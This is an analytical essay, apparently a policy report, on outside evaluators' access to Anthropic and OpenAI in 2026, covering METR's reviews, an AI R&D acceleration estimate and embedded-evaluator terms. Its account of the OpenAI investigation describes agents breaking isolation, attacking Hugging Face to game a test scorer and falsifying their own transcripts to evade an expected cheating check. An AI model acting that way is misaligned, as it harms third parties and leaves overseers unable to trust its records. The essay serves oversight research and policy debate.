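Monitoring shows more signs of progress. METR had asked for evidence that Anthropic's monitors worked, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to evaluating them. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which was METR's main concern in March. METR probably deserves some credit, though other researchers had raised both issues and Anthropic's own staff may have pressed for the same changes.

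METR's reviews clearly changed what Anthropic wrote, but have had less visible effect on what it did. The most likely example of a change in its conduct followed the discovery about training pressure in the pilot, when Anthropic suggested steps to avoid such pressure in future models. METR called this promising. Developers can revise a paragraph in a few days, while a new experiment may take months and a change to training may make a model less competitive. DeepMind Health and Axon had also more readily taken the advice that required little of them.

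METR's reviews of the Anthropic reports also came too late to affect a release. The models in the pilot were on sale before METR began, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished its March review. In every case METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Until at least October 2026, the company could have prevented METR from publishing that conclusion.

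## Two investigations in 2026, at OpenAI and at Anthropic

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it started from what the company had written and depended heavily on what Anthropic's staff knew and chose to mention. In the second half of 2026, METR's researchers worked from the underlying records in two larger projects. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI finding out how its agents came to attack another company. A METR team spent 11 weeks measuring how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but this project gave the public less evidence than the OpenAI investigation did.

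### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be cut off from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

OpenAI invited outsiders in while its own staff were still working out what had happened. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. On Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues introduce Greenblatt only as Redwood's chief scientist. Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), also treated the report as the work of two organisations. The difference matters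 a little because it affects how many institutions back the findings.

METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR could perhaps have paid for this access, since it announced that August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A smaller reviewer could not have paid, and a developer that supplies the computing power for an investigation can limit how much the investigators examine.

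OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put its data together, and OpenAI asked them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them for two more days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

The extra visits prevented at least one serious misunderstanding. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a recurring term in the agents' messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after two days, they might have published a confused account of who was directing whom.

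By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording the actions and raw chain of thought from one agent's run. Three people couldn't read all of this in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The free credits were for OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's systems probably did much of the reading. That could be a problem if those systems tend to overlook the same things as the agents under investigation.

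### What the agents were doing

An error in the test had made many of the misbehaving agents' tasks impossible to pass honestly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents also assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

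The agents were well organised. One of them gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of these on. In a random sample of 30 runs, the investigators found nine that had received work traceable to this organiser. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A developer that tests one agent at a time would be unlikely to see any of this.

The agents expected a check, so they researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record, always on a small scale. Reviewers do not usually face this problem. Polluting factories in Gujarat could influence their auditors, but the wastewater being tested could not alter the samples. Investigators of AI incidents rely on records that the AI itself may have altered, and they are least likely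 to find the most skilful falsifications.

### What the investigators could not establish

The data was missing some messages and activity, partly because the agents had also used other channels. The investigators had to reconstruct message times, and the software that sorted messages by topic was unreliable for some categories. The investigators never learned why a large share of the agents stopped working at about the same time early on 12 July.

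OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own systems, its internal investigation, and its planned fixes. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming or whether its fixes would work.

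METR had published its standard for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the first visit began. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For an even deeper investigation, it suggested retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR also thought narrower investigations could come first and give the public the basic facts quickly.

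The OpenAI investigation did well as a narrow first look. Its report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and OpenAI supplied most of the relevant transcripts, answered questions and allowed some experiments. The largest gap was in what the report covered about training. It describes how the attack developed and what reasoning the agents wrote down, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's training produced agents willing to carry out the attack, or how often they had done similar things before. A second investigation would have to answer those questions.

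OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The report's tone deserves less confidence than its facts, because the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They also admitted worrying that their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this worry had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Cotra was blunter in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

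### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic began on 12 August, before the last visit to OpenAI, and ended on 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress soon. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, AI could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their successors without human help.

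*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, the efficiency of its training methods, the code its staff produced and its spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and analyses and conducted about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics agreed in advance. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

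Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration. Refusing their help would have been foolish, but accepting it meant that METR partly relied on the people whose understanding it was there to check.

METR had already looked at the same question on a smaller scale. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, based partly on ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

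### Roughly twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company calculates by combining a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was more cautious overall. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of the reasons. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make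 an ordinary year look fast.

The unreleased models made a large difference. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, gave a figure of 1.7. METR said its own estimate was higher because it had newer data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, two of them while METR was there. A review that ended in August would have missed those two.

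thezvi explains why this matters. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then gone back to its usual pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to sustain.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to determine. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assisted human researchers and rarely made important contributions alone.

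In informal polls on Slack, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because finishing individual tasks sooner doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had likewise criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, although METR as a group believed that the rate had doubled. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and thezvi was surprised that the result surprised them. He adds that Greenblatt, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Reviewers who change their minds are more believable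 than those who find what they predicted, though they can still misread the data.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Two days after METR's assessment began, Anthropic published its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low" but was noticeably less sure of that rating. Anthropic's best tests no longer helped much because the models had reached the top of the scale.

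According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the public version said AI had made research at Anthropic significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. It omitted the private version's acknowledgment that a higher figure was plausible.

METR's measurement does not prove that the public statement was false. Suppose that progress now runs at 1.9 times its old rate and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be

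1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

and AI would be multiplying progress by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. Using the ends of METR's confidence interval instead gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.1. This rough calculation leaves out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, which would push the numbers up. It also treats rising test scores as a measure of research speed, and it uses figures from October to judge a statement about July.

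The public wording was still misleading because it left out Anthropic's doubt. A company can honestly think that a figure is probably below two and that a higher one is plausible. Readers most needed to know about that doubt because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research, which is useful only if people pay attention to it before they are certain.

In its companion review, METR judged the risk low but thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because a warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Cotra, who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. From her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

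### Conclusions without the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. METR could tell readers about the removals, under the same terms as for the companion review, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

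The company let METR publish its main conclusions freely, an improvement on Jurkovic and colleagues' review two weeks earlier, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether. If a developer suppresses a conclusion, the public may never learn that a reviewer was worried. People still know what the reviewer thinks when the developer removes only the evidence, but they can't easily tell whether the reviewer is right.

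That is a serious limitation here, because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same data might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and outsiders could not tell which team had reasoned better. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR acknowledged that this reliance on its judgement was greater than ideal.

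METR saw no significant obstacle in computing power, data or research methods that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This may be its most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to act, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR had little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

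According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

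This is a good argument, and it applies beyond Anthropic, because evidence about what makes AI research faster can also be used to speed it up. OpenAI had an easier decision in August, because investigators could describe what its agents had done to Hugging Face without explaining how to train a better model. The investigations' different subjects probably explain much of the difference in what readers got to see.

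However, McCandlish also said that the information was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and facts that could endanger the world in a rival's hands could also cost the company money. Outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which for commercial reasons. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A less confrontational method would be to show the full version to a few experts bound to secrecy, who could then say publicly whether they agreed with METR. American nuclear operators already share their confidential evaluations with an insurer that has its own reasons to read them critically.

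Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to publish a conclusion at odds with the company's public wording. But the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, may have pleased investors, so the episode doesn't show what the company would do with a conclusion likely to drive them away.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack in the same week that the investigators published theirs. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see its report before publication and did not vouch for it. OpenAI was already planning its fixes while the investigators were on site and had told them to leave those plans alone, so it is hard to credit them with any particular security measure that followed.

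The investigators' clearest effect was on the investigation itself. They asked for better data in two successive drafts, and OpenAI supplied it both times. The company may have wanted an accurate report, but it also knew that any gaps it left could appear in the published list of limitations, which gave the investigators modest leverage.

At Anthropic, McCandlish replied to METR within hours of the assessment's publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's responsible scaling officer. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would announce new safety and security measures at the same time. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold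 gave the company a good reason to clarify its position. But he replied so quickly that Anthropic must have decided on at least some of this beforehand, perhaps after reading METR's draft.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down in an essay on 12 September. METR was then one month into its assessment and had not yet seen all the data behind its final estimate. On 30 November, Amodei published another essay, about delaying a training run. It could easily look like a response to METR's findings because it came less than four weeks after them.

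But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, so the publication of METR's assessment on 5 November can't have caused the disclosure. Because a prospectus tells investors about matters that could affect the value of their shares, Anthropic had a reason to mention the delay whatever METR concluded.

METR could have influenced the decision before then, since its team had been talking to Anthropic's researchers since August. A remark in one of those meetings might have mattered more than anything in the published report. More likely, Anthropic saw its own models improving quickly and didn't need METR to tell it so. Anthropic had all of METR's data, plus some it had withheld from METR. Showing that METR made the difference would require evidence that Anthropic had intended to go ahead and changed its mind because of what the reviewers told it.

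METR had a more visible effect on people outside the company. thezvi reports that many readers came to expect powerful AI sooner, although he had already made most of that adjustment himself. These readers relied largely on METR's reputation and a single public index, because the evidence that had most persuaded METR was still at Anthropic.

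## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and 11 weeks studying Anthropic. An embedded evaluator stays longer, has a desk and a login, and may notice a problem that nobody thought to include in a contract. In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised to admit evaluators on roughly these terms. By the end of November, Anthropic had made substantial progress towards keeping its promise with one group of six people. OpenAI had signed agreements with four groups, but for narrower work and with tighter limits on whom they could talk to.

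### The promises of 12 September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Each leading company would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the rivals to do the same.

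Sam Altman answered on social media the same day. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". He promised to share details soon.

The two companies described evaluators' freedom to publish in almost identical terms. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported. But OpenAI also said it should agree with the evaluator on scope and access before any testing, and should be able to protect sensitive information.

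Contractors normally agree on the scope first, so a contractor who hears something worrying may have to renegotiate that scope before following up, whereas an employee can ask the next team about it. Most of the later complaints about OpenAI stem from this difference.

### Anthropic's first choice

In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty's work would include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behaved as intended. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

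Anthropic was paying for the evaluation and already had a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that the two companies had each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. His staff may be honest, but a harsh report on Claude could damage a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation.

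The evaluators' open letter also came out in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The signers wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be safe from retaliation. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

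Accenture also fits poorly with Anthropic's own standards for evaluator independence. The Decoder describes an Anthropic proposal for regulation that would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would prevent developers from seeking out a lenient one. Anthropic's October requirements for embedded evaluators again included financial and operational independence, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

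By then Anthropic described its work with every evaluator except METR as early-stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Restricting what a reviewer with a conflict of interest can publish doesn't make it more independent, though such limits may be sensible for a newcomer.

### Bargaining over what evaluators could publish

Despite the promises of editorial freedom, two people familiar with the contract negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

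Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

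These replies contradict less of the Reuters story than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company can control a lot through redactions alone. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Much of this came from the companies' fear of leaks. One idea under discussion was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it might force METR, which works with several developers, to choose between them. Evaluators would also lose the chance to compare companies' practices.

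On 14 October METR published its own proposed terms, Reuters reported. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and the public would be told about any redactions or limits on access. In a separate October proposal on assessing unreleased models, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones. Neither proposal, as reported, would have let METR overrule a developer.

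### What METR got at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. It sorted outside evaluators into three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started here, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.
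- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public.
- The top tier has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's. METR was the only member.

Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This allowed much broader discussion than METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed, for which METR had agreed on a list of interview topics in advance.

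The evaluators could not see customer data, legally privileged material, or the architecture of the models, meaning their basic technical design. The first two exclusions probably did little to limit METR's work. The third could matter more, because a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken one of the main ways of catching deception. Clubic reports that Anthropic feared leaks, since these evaluators may also work for other companies, but would generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justified it.

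METR also agreed to restrict access within its own organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. This protects Anthropic, but it leaves the six with fewer colleagues who can check their reasoning.

Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

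### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on the company's investigation.

Both men linked their dismissals to outside reviewers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR had been his job. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired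 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, was forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

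Outsiders can't settle this dispute. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific account of what the researchers had done. The researchers said in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. An employee can do valuable work with reviewers and still break a confidentiality rule, especially if the job is to explain confidential things to outsiders.

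The effect on everyone else at OpenAI depends less on who is right. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, without being told why. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, its remaining staff had to guess what was allowed. The cautious response is to tell evaluators less, which lowers *d* in the first section's model even if no contract changes.

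### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups and said the agreements supported its commitments under a White House accord it had signed in September. The groups would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training). thezvi quotes the terms at length.

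- Apollo Research would place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to ask whether models could secretly work against their developers. It would test four claims: that training had not rewarded such subversion, that strong tests did not bring it out, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR could set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring was still awaiting agreement on its scope.
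- Transluce would spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience would be OpenAI's own researchers, though it would also publish some of what it learned.

Goodfire looks more like a supplier than a reviewer. thezvi describes its role as close to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of its independence, but it is unlikely to provide an audit for people outside OpenAI.

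The restrictions on Apollo are the best documented. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety check before using a model inside the company. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for proof in the records it can see. If OpenAI declined and the records didn't show whether it happened, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

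There is a reasonable case for this rule. Engineers can be wrong about what other teams did, and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company and embarrassing for Apollo. Reviewers should look for documents anyway. But the rule gives the company under review a say over testimony about its own conduct, and Apollo may not be able to see the documents that would prove the engineer right. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so the company doesn't have a complete veto, but readers will learn little from such a report.

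Combined with the limits on contact, the rule also means that an engineer who isn't on the approved list can't say anything of substance before OpenAI knows she wants to talk. After the dismissals, many engineers would probably decide not to talk.

All three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak said publicly that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched evaluators negotiate with the company over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's promise. thezvi points out that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first purpose Amodei listed for embedded evaluators.

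OpenAI's defenders can fairly say these studies are useful. Outsiders have rarely been able to test a developer's checkpoints and training data, and Apollo has named in advance the claims it will test, so OpenAI can't easily redefine success later. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships. The agreements are better than most earlier testing, but they don't provide the access Altman promised.

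| | Anthropic with METR (October) | OpenAI with its four assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Specified questions about training, tests and monitoring |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Limited for Apollo and Transluce to people OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can ask for others |
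| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Internal Slack, and for Apollo anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Reports appear after OpenAI redacts them, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
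| Power to stop a model | None announced | None announced |

### Trade secrets and the public

Anthropic describes its arrangement with evaluators as an exchange. It withholds some information about its models from the public for safety and commercial reasons, but shows evaluators much more. In return, the evaluators publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

The exchange works only if evaluators can say something definite. Anthropic's written categories are an improvement, because a company that has to list in advance what it considers secret can't add a new category when an evaluator finds something awkward. OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That promise is harder to enforce, since almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, and an evaluator can rarely prove why the company cut a passage.

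Even with good redaction categories, readers can't check whether a particular redaction went too far. METR can tell them that it did, but if Anthropic disagrees, nobody else can see the full text to judge who is right. A third party with access to that text could settle the dispute, but neither company's announced terms provide for one.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware, it is funded by donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and by public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August is a lot for a nonprofit of its kind, and it means METR could keep operating if it lost Anthropic's goodwill, while a small firm that depends on fees could not. But Anthropic's reported $1 billion commitment alongside Accenture is about 14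 times as large.

Philanthropy has weaknesses too. Donors can lose interest or have their own views about AI, and there may not be enough of them to pay for a permanent team at every large developer. A paying client, by contrast, has to keep paying as the work grows. METR also accepts free use of companies' models, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, so it isn't entirely independent of their support.

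Even when evaluators take no fee, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who comes in, as critics told Reuters, and can choose someone else next time. That puts pressure on evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that they have very privileged access and know "whether explicitly or implicitly" that it comes at a cost.

The reforms in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. METR's arrangement addresses only payment. The assignment system in Anthropic's regulatory proposal would address selection. Several developers could set up such a system before any law requires it, by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body match evaluators to companies.

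### Six people in a company of thousands

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that evaluators with an employee's access will have as much material to follow as an employee does, and that six people who are also designing their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. In large security audits he had seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they reached and leave the rest unexamined. He wanted to see whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable.

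He is right that six people can't vouch for the whole company, but they can still do a great deal. The nuclear peer review at Nine Mile Point took 20 people two weeks, or 40 person-weeks. Six people working full time would match that in less than seven weeks and could then keep going. This comparison somewhat overstates what METR can do, because nuclear reviewers arrive with written standards and a settled method, while METR has to work out much of its method as it goes.

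It also matters whether an embedded team can choose what to investigate, as Gujarat's regulator did when it picked its own inspection targets. Under Anthropic's terms, a team of six that hears about a strange training run in casual conversation can drop its other work and investigate. A small staff is a bigger problem under OpenAI's terms, because the team has to keep to a fixed list of questions.

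AI agents can help with the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators found theirs unreliable. A team that depends on agents may not know what the agents missed.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic have defended embedding evaluators by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators keep examiners inside the bank who can spot dangerous practices before they harm the public. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

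The parallel holds best on information. A visitor sees what the company has prepared, while a resident learns which teams are under pressure, which warnings people ignore and whose assurances to trust. Similarly, Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. At Peach Bottom, engineers working on the shifts reported the sleeping operators, whom INPO's visiting experts apparently missed.

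But an evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff for months may begin to see its problems as they do, as difficult and well understood. She may also not want to embarrass people she eats lunch with, and may hope to work there herself. METR had already admitted that its need for good relationships affected its judgement when it was mostly working from outside, and working inside Anthropic could make this worse.

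Krell thinks the bank comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Rotation is the easiest of these to copy. If METR replaced two of its six people every few months, the team would keep its knowledge of the company and regularly gain members with no friends there. This is difficult because few people are qualified, and Anthropic would have to trust each newcomer with its secrets.

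A bank examiner works inside the bank but is employed by a public agency. The bank doesn't select the examiner and can't end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable, and the agency can order the bank to make changes. Anthropic's evaluators also work inside the company they review, but they have no such agency behind them. Amodei (2026), in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Such legislation would bring the arrangement closer to the banking model.

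### The first published results

As of late November, METR had published no report identified as the work of the six people at Anthropic. Apollo promised two reports, one on whether training gave models reasons to subvert their developers and the other on tests, internal use and detection. If Apollo began when OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months would end around mid-March 2027.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI came closest to producing a result. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several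 serious weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Two people therefore found important flaws in three weeks, which is encouraging for a team of six. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is clear progress by comparison.

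The pilot's subject was also easy, because OpenAI had good reason to want holes in its monitoring closed and could close them without giving up a product. Embedded evaluators will face a harder test when they find something that would delay a valuable model.

### Whether an embedded evaluator can stop anything

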